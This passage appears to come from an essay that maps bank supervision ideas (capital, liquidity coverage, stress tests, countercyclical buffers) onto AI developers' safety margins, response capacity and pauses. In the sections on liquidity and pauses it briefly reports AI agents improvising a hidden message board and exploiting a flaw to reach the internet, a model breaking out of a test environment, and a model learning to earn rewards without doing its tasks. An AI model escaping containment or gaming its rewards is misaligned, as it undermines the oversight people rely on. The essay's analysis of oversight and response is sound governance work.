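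Examiners could reduce the guesswork by relying on facts they can check. Under the EU code, for example, developers should keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and check at least every six months who has access. They should also get outside security reviews and hire testers to try to break in. A supervisor could go further and ask testers to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights.

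Tests by hired teams would provide good evidence of protection against criminals and insiders, but much less of protection against states, because no hired team has a state's resources. The supervisor would probably have to treat protection against states as unproven, which might give every leading developer the same poor score. Such a score would be useless for comparing companies, but it may well describe the industry accurately.

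### Developers that publish their weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Applied literally, the cap would give all these models the worst possible score, which makes no sense for a small model that couldn't help anyone do serious harm.

RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model that is already public. Under the EU code, a developer's security duties end when it publishes the weights. The code also exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download, presumably because stealing it would add little to the danger.

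These are sensible rules for security, but they would create a loophole in a rating, because a developer could erase a bad security score by publishing the model. An examiner should treat publication like a theft and grade the protection that remains. The developer's filters and monitoring would earn no credit, because users can remove them or run the model without them. Its safety case would have to rest on an inability argument that allows for anything others might later do to the model. The 27-hour model would probably fail, unless the developer could show that outsiders would improve it far more slowly than the industry improves its own models.

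The exemption for weaker models also means that one company's release could affect another's rating. If a competitor published a model slightly better than the hypothetical developer's, the theft of the developer's weights would matter much less, and the cap might no longer apply. The developer's score would then improve without any effort, although the world would be no safer. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese companies published models that close to the frontier, the security of a US model would matter most during its first year.

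A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can hold them back at first, which the EU code lists as one possible safety measure. The delay gives testers time to find dangerous abilities while the developer can still restrict access, though the developer needs enough staff and computing power to respond in time. If testers find a dangerous ability after publication, the developer can only warn people about it.

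## Liquidity: the capacity to respond in time

A bank can own more than it owes and still fail within days, because depositors can ask for their money at any time while borrowers repay over years. If the toy bank had sold loans in a hurry to meet two withdrawals of 15, it would have lost 5 of its 8 in equity. A third withdrawal would have cost another 3.75 and left the bank owing more than it owned, even with every borrower paying on time. Depositors who expect this have good reason to withdraw early, and their withdrawals hasten the failure.

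After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, through which central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, introduced the liquidity coverage ratio:

liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 stressed days

Large banks must normally keep the ratio at 100% or above. Liquid assets are cash and whatever a bank can sell quickly for close to full value, such as government bonds. The rule estimates outflows by assuming that each kind of deposit leaves at a set rate. Under the US version, a bank must assume it will lose 3% of stable, insured household deposits in the month, but 40% of most uninsured business deposits. It can subtract from these outflows only half of what ordinary borrowers are due to repay, because it will have to keep lending to them.

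The toy bank is too small for the rule to apply, but the calculation still works. Suppose its 92 in deposits consists of 60 from insured households and 32 from uninsured businesses, and borrowers are due to repay 2 this month:

net outflows = (3% × 60) + (40% × 32) − (50% × 2) = 13.6

liquidity coverage ratio = 10 ÷ 13.6 = 74%

The bank would need another 3.6 in cash to reach 100%, however good its loans were.

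### What a developer would need to have ready

Just as a bank must meet withdrawals, an AI developer must respond to urgent safety problems, such as a tester finding a way around a filter or a model breaking out of its test environment. Response capacity is the staff, computing power, tools and authority a developer can put to work on a safety problem within a set time. A rich company with fairly safe models can still run short if problems arrive faster than it can fix, restrict or withdraw the affected models.

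| Resource | Liquid | Looks liquid but is not |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | On call, with up-to-date tests | Already committed to the next release |
| Computing power | Doing work the company can interrupt | Promised to others, or unsuited to safety work |
| Rollback and shutdown | Staff have done it recently | Exists only as a written plan |
| Fallback model | Has its own safety case and can do customers' work | Has the same fault as the model it replaces |
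| Authority | Staff on duty can stop a run | Needs approval from executives with a launch to protect |

Evaluators are more useful when they work fast. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its bioweapon filters and compared it with bug bounties, in which the company pays outsiders to find weaknesses. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight test questions on each of three generations of filters. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. With such a tool, the same staff could check many more safeguards in a stressed month, although someone would still have to fix any weaknesses they found.

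In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing practice tasks for reinforcement learning faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on each task that the automated checks flagged, and the review team had no spare time. Anthropic admits that flawed tasks began to outpace its ability to filter or fix them, and that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Reassigning staff helps, but slowly. The product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security work in April had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to their old jobs. Most teams met the criteria by early summer, which is quick for a reorganization but well outside a 30-day window.

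Giving staff the authority to pause work takes almost no resources and can save the most time. OpenAI now pages its safety, security and research teams when its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company was much slower before the Hugging Face incident. Its agents turned a software tool into an improvised message board and later used an unknown flaw in the tool to reach the internet. OpenAI has conceded that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

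The clearest evidence that a developer can withdraw a leading model quickly comes from a forced withdrawal. On June 12, 2026, days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was unavailable within hours, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. LBC reported that Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The models stayed off the market for about twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

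The shutdown procedure works, and Anthropic survived using it, but the order left the company no choice. The withdrawal angered customers across the cybersecurity and technology sectors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Executives would find it much harder to make the same decision themselves on uncertain evidence. A supervisor should be less willing to assume that a developer would switch off a model as more customers build on it.

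Older models can limit the disruption if they don't share the fault. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models. If testers had instead found a flaw in a training method used for all the company's models, Anthropic would have had no safe fallback to offer.

### A response coverage ratio

No regulator or developer calculates anything like the following ratio, which copies the structure of the banks' rule:

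response coverage ratio = safety reassessments the developer can complete in a month ÷ reassessments a severe stress would require

A reassessment means testing a model again in one particular use, then strengthening its safeguards or restricting it if necessary. The hypothetical developer needed three on the day an outside tester overturned its inability argument, one each for the chat app, the programming tool and the office assistant. If its staff can complete two in a month:

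2 ÷ 3 = 67%

With the corrected elicitation allowance of 2.5, the 27-hour model was really at 67.5 hours when the developer tested it. At the assumed growth rate, the developer's models would reach the 100-hour threshold two months after that test. If the outside tester reports the mistake one month after the test, the developer has one month left to respond. At two reassessments a month, it finishes the third reassessment six weeks after the report, so one product spends about two weeks past the threshold before the developer has rechecked its safeguards.

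The developer could hire more evaluators or take the office assistant offline until they could reassess it. If it took the assistant offline, it would need only two reassessments that month, and its coverage would be 100%. Banks have no such option, because a bank that refuses withdrawals has failed. For a developer, having a product that it can and would withdraw improves coverage as much as extra staff would.

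Separate safety arguments would also help. If each of the three products had had its own, the tester's discovery would have required one reassessment instead of three, and coverage would have been 200%. Concentration therefore increases a developer's need for liquidity as well as making its asset quality fragile.

A supervisor would have to count capacity strictly. If one of the two reassessments depends on people who are testing the next model, and the company would not delay that model's release, then real capacity is one and coverage is 33%. The best check would be an unannounced drill in which the supervisor picks a product and times its reassessment. Bank examiners are moving in this direction by proposing that banks confirm their access to emergency funding in advance.

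The choice of stress is harder to justify. Regulators based the assumed deposit losses partly on what happened to banks in past crises. Nobody has comparable records for AI, so the required number of reassessments, whether three or ten, would rest on a judgment about which assumptions could fail together.

### Promises to pause

The main test of a developer's liquidity is whether it can pause training and releases. A pause can make up for a shortage of response capacity, because the developer stops adding to the problems its staff have to assess. It also helps when nobody yet knows how to fix a fault.

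In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training, or a long delay between training a model and releasing it. It also intended to keep existing models available to its partners in the meantime. This was close to a liquidity policy, because it covered how the company would get through a pause as well as when it would start one.

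The promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, also made weaker future safeguards Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not keep up. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it wanted to avoid, pausing while rivals carried on, had not yet arisen.

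Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so the change worried them less than it worried others. They think it is better for the company to admit that it might not pause than to leave in place a promise it would break. They also suggest Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. That would be the nearest thing to a reserve requirement in any developer's policy, and a supervisor could check it much more easily than an intention to pause.

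### Pauses that happened

Developers stopped work several times in 2026, and Anthropic's longer pauses all came after it had dropped the promise:

| Start | What the company did | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid part of Mythos Preview's training | Three days of training | The model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month | Flawed tasks were outpacing review |
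| Summer | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Break-ins during cybersecurity tests |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model | At least six weeks | Higher standard of alignment and security |

During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks it was using and reinstated them only after fixing them. It could roll back the model in February because it had saved a copy from before the bad behavior appeared. But in four of the five cases, the company had already found a fault or suffered an incident when it acted. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the summer's pauses but said the industry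 needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

The delay Anthropic announced on November 30 was the exception. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from model capabilities and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller-scale research continues, which will let the company make up some of the lost time.

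Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had finished training one set of models and would have turned to refining them anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would invite a whistleblower. A supervisor could settle the question by comparing the company's computing schedule before and after the decision.

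Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's model's median estimate for the six-week training delay as only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that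 a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effects are small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Three days would raise the hypothetical developer's safety margin only slightly, from 1.39 to about 1.42. But a delay can add far more to response capacity than to the margin. If 100 people worked only on safety for six weeks, they would put in 600 working weeks, or roughly 12 years of one person's work, though some of that time would go to learning unfamiliar jobs. Critics who judge the delay only by how much it slows AI progress are considering its effect on the developer's capital but not on liquidity.

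The slowdown Anthropic has offered is short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. The 2026 pauses show that developers can stop some of their work for weeks, but it is not known whether one could stop for a year while its rivals continued.

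### What spare capacity costs

Liquidity is expensive for banks because cash earns less than loans. A developer would also lose money by keeping evaluators and computing power idle, but it can use them for other work if it can interrupt that work when needed.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, offers a way to estimate the cost. The paper models a developer that gives 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. The value of customers' services rises with the square root of their computing power, and so does the speed of research. Suppose the developer moves a tenth of all its computing power to safety for one month. If it takes this from customers, they lose about 12% of that month's services:

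1 − √(35 ÷ 45) = 11.8%

If it takes it from capability research instead, that research slows by about 11%, which sets the company back roughly three days:

1 − √(40 ÷ 50) = 10.6%

An occasional month like this seems manageable. Gan is mainly interested in a transfer lasting the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts. If customers gave up 11.5% of the value of their services over that period, safety research could have nearly 15% of the computing power instead of 5%. In the model, this cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of the same budget early cuts it to 51%, because early discoveries protect everything that comes later.

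The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents the results as consequences of such judgments, not as estimates of the real risk. If the probability starts at 25% instead, the early spending cuts it to 14%. The case for spending early holds from either starting point, and is a reason not to copy banks too closely. Cash keeps its value until a bank needs it, but safety research that a developer postpones can't protect the models it builds in the meantime. A developer should therefore use its reserve for safety work in normal times and redirect it in an emergency.

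Gan also considers whether a developer should take computing power from customers or from capability research. This depends on how much of the computing power could serve customers once the developer has finished its most advanced model. If nearly all of it could, customers would lose a great deal from a delay to that model, and taking computing power from them now does less harm. But according to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that share, Gan finds that taking computing power from capability research does less harm.

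In its share filing, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests it can easily be moved between uses. Anthropic also says that demand has usually exceeded capacity, so any computing power it moves to safety has to come from some other use. It warns too that it could end up with equipment poorly suited to its needs. Safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research and often contributes to it, so a company could label ordinary research as its safety reserve, and a supervisor would struggle to detect this.

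### Whether a developer could suffer a run

In a bank run, depositors hurry to withdraw their money because those who withdraw last may get nothing. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did this in 2023. An AI developer depends on its staff, customers and investors, and each group could leave for different reasons.

Staff come closest to behaving like depositors, because each has more reason to leave if the others do. A lab without its researchers has poor prospects, and its shares are worth little. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. In between, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. Had they left, OpenAI would still have had its models but almost nobody who could deal with a problem in them. That dispute was about who ran the company, but a serious accident could also cause staff to leave en masse, at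 the time when the developer most needed its evaluators.

Customers can leave faster than staff. Nolan describes companies trying to look careful without slowing down so much that customers switch to a more capable rival. Unlike a bank withdrawal, which drains cash, a customer's departure frees computing power. A developer that lost a tenth of its usage could put that computing power into safety work in the short run, but the lost revenue would later force it to cut costs.

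Shareholders cannot withdraw their money from the company, only sell their shares to someone else. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 offering price the week before news of its delay, then rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. One morning's prices are weak evidence, but they don't support the idea that investors punish every pause. Investors could still refuse to provide new money, which would matter more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, given their cash positions.

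The race between developers resembles a bank run more closely than any of these departures does. Depositors would all be better off if everyone left their money in the bank, but nobody wants to be the last to withdraw. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies similarly wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Governments calm depositors by insuring their money, which makes it safe to wait. The equivalent for developers would be a limit that applied to all of them and that each could verify. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a limit.

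A central bank can also rescue a sound bank by lending it cash against its loans, but a developer can't borrow response capacity as easily. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and other outside groups after the Hugging Face incident, but outsiders need access and time to learn a company's systems. Expertise is also less interchangeable than cash, since an expert on pathogens can't repair a leaky test environment. Finally, a bank that pays a depositor has met that demand for good, whereas a developer that finishes a reassessment on time may learn that its model is more dangerous than it thought and have more work to do.

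## Market sensitivity: exposure to fast capability jumps

Silicon Valley Bank ended 2022 with more capital than most of its peers. Its parent company's main capital ratio was 12%, compared with an average of 10% at other large US banks. Ten weeks later the bank failed. Its investments had left it exposed to rising interest rates, and when rates rose, the resulting losses led to a run.

### How rising interest rates broke Silicon Valley Bank

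The bank's customers were mostly start-ups backed by venture capital. While interest rates were low, investors invested heavily in these companies, which deposited the money, and the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. By the end of 2022 the group had about $212 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of its 2023 review of the failure, describes how the bank put much of these deposits into long-term, government-backed mortgage bonds.

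These bonds were very unlikely to default, but their value depended heavily on interest rates. The bonds that the bank planned to hold to maturity came to roughly $90 billion and had an average duration of 6.2 years. By the formula used for the toy bank, each percentage point that rates rose would reduce their value by about:

6.2 × 0.01 × $90 billion = $5.6 billion

As at the toy bank, the capital ratio did not show this loss, but depositors could force the bank to sell. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at its peers.

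On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion in new equity. Depositors took this as a sign of distress and withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to ask for over $100 billion more on March 10, and California's regulator closed it that morning.

Silicon Valley Bank's ratings had given little warning of its failure. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the parent company) reports that examiners had scored the bank's sensitivity to market risk at 2, or satisfactory, since 2018. They decided in November 2022 to lower it to 3. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* records that staff mentioned the coming downgrade again in January, but the bank failed before they sent the downgrade letter. Its liquidity score was 1,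 the best possible, until August 2022, and 2 after that. Only its management and composite scores had reached 3.

The bank's own figures were more alarming. It measured how changes in interest rates would affect its interest income over the next year and the economic value of its equity. By the first measure, higher rates looked profitable, because many of its loans would pay more while most of its depositors earned no interest. By the second, the calculation in which the toy bank lost 7.2 out of 8, the bank exceeded its own limits for most of the time from September 2020 to October 2022.

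Managers paid attention to income, and during 2022 they removed the bank's hedges against rising rates, partly to take profits on them. In April they changed an assumption about how long depositors would stay, which made the exposure look smaller although the bank still owned the same bonds. Examiners felt little urgency to look more closely at a component with a satisfactory score, and they put off a full examination of the bank's interest rate risk until the third quarter of 2023.

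Sensitivity measures how much a change outside the bank would affect the other components, such as capital and liquidity. When interest rates rose, Silicon Valley Bank lost economic capital, could sell its safest assets only at a loss, and could no longer raise enough cash to pay its depositors.

### What could move a developer's other components

The pace at which AI becomes more capable is the closest thing an AI developer has to an interest rate. A change in that pace can affect the developer in several ways.

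A developer's own new model may turn out more capable than the developer forecast, since it can't choose how capable a model will be when it decides to train one. Such a model brings in customers while it uses up the safety margin, so a company that watched only its revenue would welcome the shock. As at Silicon Valley Bank, the effect on income may hide the effect on the safety margin.

An old model can also become more dangerous when someone finds a better way to use it. In the running example, the outside tester raised the elicitation allowance from 1.5 to 2.5, which changed the condition of three products that the developer had not modified.

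A rival's release leaves the developer's own model unchanged, but it may reveal a method that everyone can copy, which speeds up the whole industry. It may also tempt the developer to cut its tests short to keep its customers. If the rival publishes the weights, people the developer's filters had blocked can use the rival's model instead.

Finally, falling costs make an existing capability available to more people. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The decline slows from about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the score to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.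 An attacker with $1,000 could have bought about 3,300 answers of that quality at the January 2025 price and 2.5 million at the later price.

Roodman and Bye suggest that some of the early fall in price may occur because companies charge a premium until they face competition, but an attacker benefits from a lower price whatever the reason. Cost doesn't appear in the safety margin formula, because a cheaper model with the same time horizon is no closer to the threshold, but it does matter for safeguards. A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts offers little protection against someone who can afford a million, because about a thousand will get through. A developer that assumed attacks were expensive when it set a threshold or tested a filter would have to revisit that work as prices fell.

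### How well anyone can measure the pace

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

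These measurements are getting harder because evaluators are running out of tasks that the best models fail. METR's older set had only 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

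That result also led Ajeya Cotra to revise a forecast. In January she had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after that model and more than doubled its time horizon, a pace of one doubling every two months. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the first forecast and far below the second, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, so it doesn't settle which was better.

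Developers rarely publish what they expect from a model before they train it, so outsiders usually can't tell when a model has surprised the company that made it. A supervisor could require developers to file a forecast before each large training run and compare it with the result. Banks test their own risk models this way, a practice called back-testing. Silicon Valley Bank did not back-test its interest rate model, which predicted rising income in 2022 while income was falling.

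Even a settled measurement can change when evaluators improve their methods. In January, METR (2026) replaced some of its tasks and re-estimated its existing results. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. In the running example, this change alone would raise the estimate at the next test from 72 hours to about 82.

The growth rate is still more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 27 hours could then have a true time horizon of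 12 or 62 hours. This matters less if the developer set its threshold using the same tasks, because the error would affect both the threshold and the model's measured time horizon.

Doublings of the time horizon also differ in how much improvement they represent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the length of 228 tasks with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so a model could multiply its time horizon in that range without improving much. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. One doubling is therefore a reasonable size of shock for a model with a 27-hour time horizon, though nobody has enough very long tasks to be sure.

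Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that all such figures exaggerate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI performs on real work inside their own companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's doubling rate.

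A developer would need to choose a time horizon to suit each danger. If the danger came from AI managing long, messy projects, the developer in the running example might have far more room than its margin suggests. But looking for a security flaw is more like a benchmark task, because the goal is clear and it's possible to check whether an attack worked. For software tasks with very precise specifications, Cotra thought in March that AI could already do more than 100 hours' worth of work.

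There is also evidence that progress has sped up recently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the difference.

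A different measure gives a much larger change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity itself therefore fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. The two comparisons cover different companies and abilities, but a supervisor who wanted to test developers against "a doubling of the pace" would first have to specify how pace is measured.

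### Two shocks to the running example

The hypothetical developer expects its models to be at 72 hours by the next test, against a threshold of 100. It has assumed that time horizons will keep doubling every 3.6 months. Suppose that right after the last test the doubling time falls to two months. That is a 1.8-fold acceleration, slightly smaller than the one METR estimates has happened since October 2025:

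27 × 1.5 × 2^(3 ÷ 2) = 115 hours

Or suppose that the pace stays the same, but the developer's next release is twice as capable as the model it replaces:

27 × 1.5 × 2 × 1.78 = 144 hours

Opus 4.6 made a jump of about that size, if METR's central estimate was right. Both shocks take the developer past its threshold, and the damage then spreads to its other components:

| | No shock | Doubling every two months | Release doubles capability |
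|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the next test | 72 hours | 115 hours | 144 hours |
| Safety margin | 1.39 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Time from the last test to the threshold | 4.7 months | 2.6 months | 1.1 months |
| Deployments below special mention | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Reassessments needed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Reassessments possible in a month | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last column assumes that the release comes right after the test.

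In the first shock, the developer's capital runs out after 2.6 months, but the developer doesn't notice until it tests again at three months. The chat app, the programming tool and the office assistant then fall to doubtful together, as they did after the outside tester's discovery. Response coverage is again 67%, so the developer has to restrict one product, probably the office assistant, while its staff work on the other two. One of those two would still run for a month before anyone checked its safeguards against the more capable model.

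In the second shock, the developer knows about the jump as soon as it tests the new release. It has 1.1 months until the threshold, just enough for two reassessments. The third would be about 12 days late, so the developer would have to restrict one product in this case too.

A developer can withdraw a release that is too capable and go back to the previous model, whereas Silicon Valley Bank couldn't undo a rise in interest rates. This remedy doesn't work if the jump in capability comes from someone finding a better way to use the previous model.

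The size of the first shock follows a rule much like the one for bonds, with the interval between tests in place of duration and the number of doublings per month in place of the interest rate:

margin lost = months between tests × change in doublings per month

3 × (1 ÷ 2 − 1 ÷ 3.6) = 0.67 doublings

The developer's margin of 1.39 equals 0.47 doublings, so the shock uses it up. With monthly tests, the same acceleration would use up only 0.22 doublings before the developer found out. The first monthly test would show the model at 57 hours instead of the expected 49, with 1.6 months left before the threshold. In that time the staff could finish all three reassessments, and the developer wouldn't have to restrict anything.

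By the same numbers, the developer can withstand a sudden jump of up to 39% before the next test, or a doubling time as short as 2.3 months. Banks call calculating this breaking point a reverse stress test, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on which shock is most likely. A supervisor could ask whether a jump of 39% is improbable enough for the developer to ignore, and after the history of Opus 4.6, it clearly is not.

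Banks can also hedge by buying contracts that pay out when interest rates change. No contract would restore a developer's safety margin, but a second safety argument, such as strong filters on the chat app, offers some of the same protection because the developer could then wait to reassess the app. Such filters cost money and sometimes block legitimate customers, so they look wasteful as long as the first argument holds. Silicon Valley Bank's managers similarly gave up their hedges when they thought the hedges would reduce profits.

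### What bank stress tests add

A stress test calculates how much of a firm's buffers would remain after a specified severe shock. Central banks in the United States and Europe began to rely on these tests after the 2008 crisis. The supervisor writes a scenario, such as unemployment reaching 10% while house prices and shares fall sharply. Models estimate the resulting loan losses and lost income for each quarter, and the supervisor subtracts these from the bank's capital. The result that matters is the lowest capital ratio the bank reaches during the scenario.

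The Federal Reserve then turns the result into a requirement. A large bank has to hold enough capital in normal times to absorb the fall that the test projects and still meet the basic minimum, which is 4.5% for the main ratio. If the scenario were the toy bank's loan loss, its ratio would drop from 8.9% to 5.7%, a fall of 3.2 points. Leaving dividends aside, it would need:

4.5% + 3.2% = 7.7%

With 8.9% the toy bank would pass, though it is far too small for the rule to apply. The same method would work for safety margins, although no regulator runs such a test on AI developers. The shorter doubling time multiplies the running example's estimate by 1.59 (115 ÷ 72), so the developer would need a margin of at least 1.59 beforehand to stay below the threshold. A release that doubles capability would require a margin of 2. The developer has 1.39, so it would fail both tests and would have to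 slow down or test more often before any shock arrived.

The method's usefulness depends on the scenario. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac comfortably passed their regulator's stress tests before 2008, then needed about $190 billion of public money. House prices fell by 13% in the regulator's worst case, but by 18% in the crisis. The regulator had also not updated its model with newer data. This problem would be worse for an AI supervisor. If it had based its scenario on the growth of 2019 to 2025, when time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, it would have treated the running example's normal conditions as an extreme shock.

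Firms can also weaken a test by choosing their own assumptions. In the summer of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's internal stress test showed that it would run short of cash within 30 days of a crisis. The projected shortfall was about $18 billion at the end of August. In October its managers changed two assumptions, which reduced the modelled cash needs by about $8 billion and $5 billion. The Federal Reserve concluded that this was not an appropriate way to get back within limits, because the bank had no more cash than before. At an AI developer, the elicitation allowance would be the obvious assumption to change. Cutting it from 1.5 to 1 would lower the estimate under the faster doubling time from 115 hours to 76, and the developer would pass.

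*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for applying these methods to AI. It focuses on models that developers use internally, which are usually the most capable and the least regulated. Mehta proposes exercises in which one team plays an attacker or simulates an accident and another responds. The scenarios include an insider stealing a model, a compromised training pipeline and a surge in capability at several labs at once. Observers would measure how long the participants take to assess the problem, how many adopt the recommended fix, how long an intruder stays undetected and how good the reports are.

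These exercises would test people instead of balance sheets, which suits AI. The running example assumes that the developer can complete two reassessments a month, and an exercise would show whether it can. The scenario involving several labs matters most, because developers that plan separately for an emergency might all rely on the same outside help. If three developers count on the same team of outside testers, each appears to have enough response capacity, but two of them would have to wait in an industry-wide surge. Mehta lists other links through which trouble could spread, such as shared cloud providers, training data and test suites. Anthropic's four testing incidents all occurred in exercises from one outside partner, which shows how much can depend on such a link.

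The Bank of England's 2027 test assesses whether banks could withstand threats from AI, so a good result would not be evidence about the condition of AI developers.

### Buffers that tighten when progress speeds up

Banks tend to lend most freely just before a crisis, when losses are low and risk seems low. Basel III, the set of international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, therefore includes a countercyclical buffer. When credit grows unusually fast, regulators can require banks to hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, which comes to 2.25 for the toy bank. As a guide, regulators look at how far the ratio of credit to GDP has risen above its long-term trend. When the losses come, they lift the requirement so that banks can use the capital and continue to lend.

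Mehta proposes a similar rule for AI, with stricter controls when capabilities advance quickly and looser ones when progress slows. The guide would be a Capability Surge Index. It starts from a measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of effective compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 40. The index is the recent rate of change in this score, added up across the most important labs. Two faster signals supplement it: whether any model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities, and how quickly scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. A government coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how much to tighten controls. Tightening would involve practical measures such as stricter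 isolation of models, slower deployment and more independent audits.

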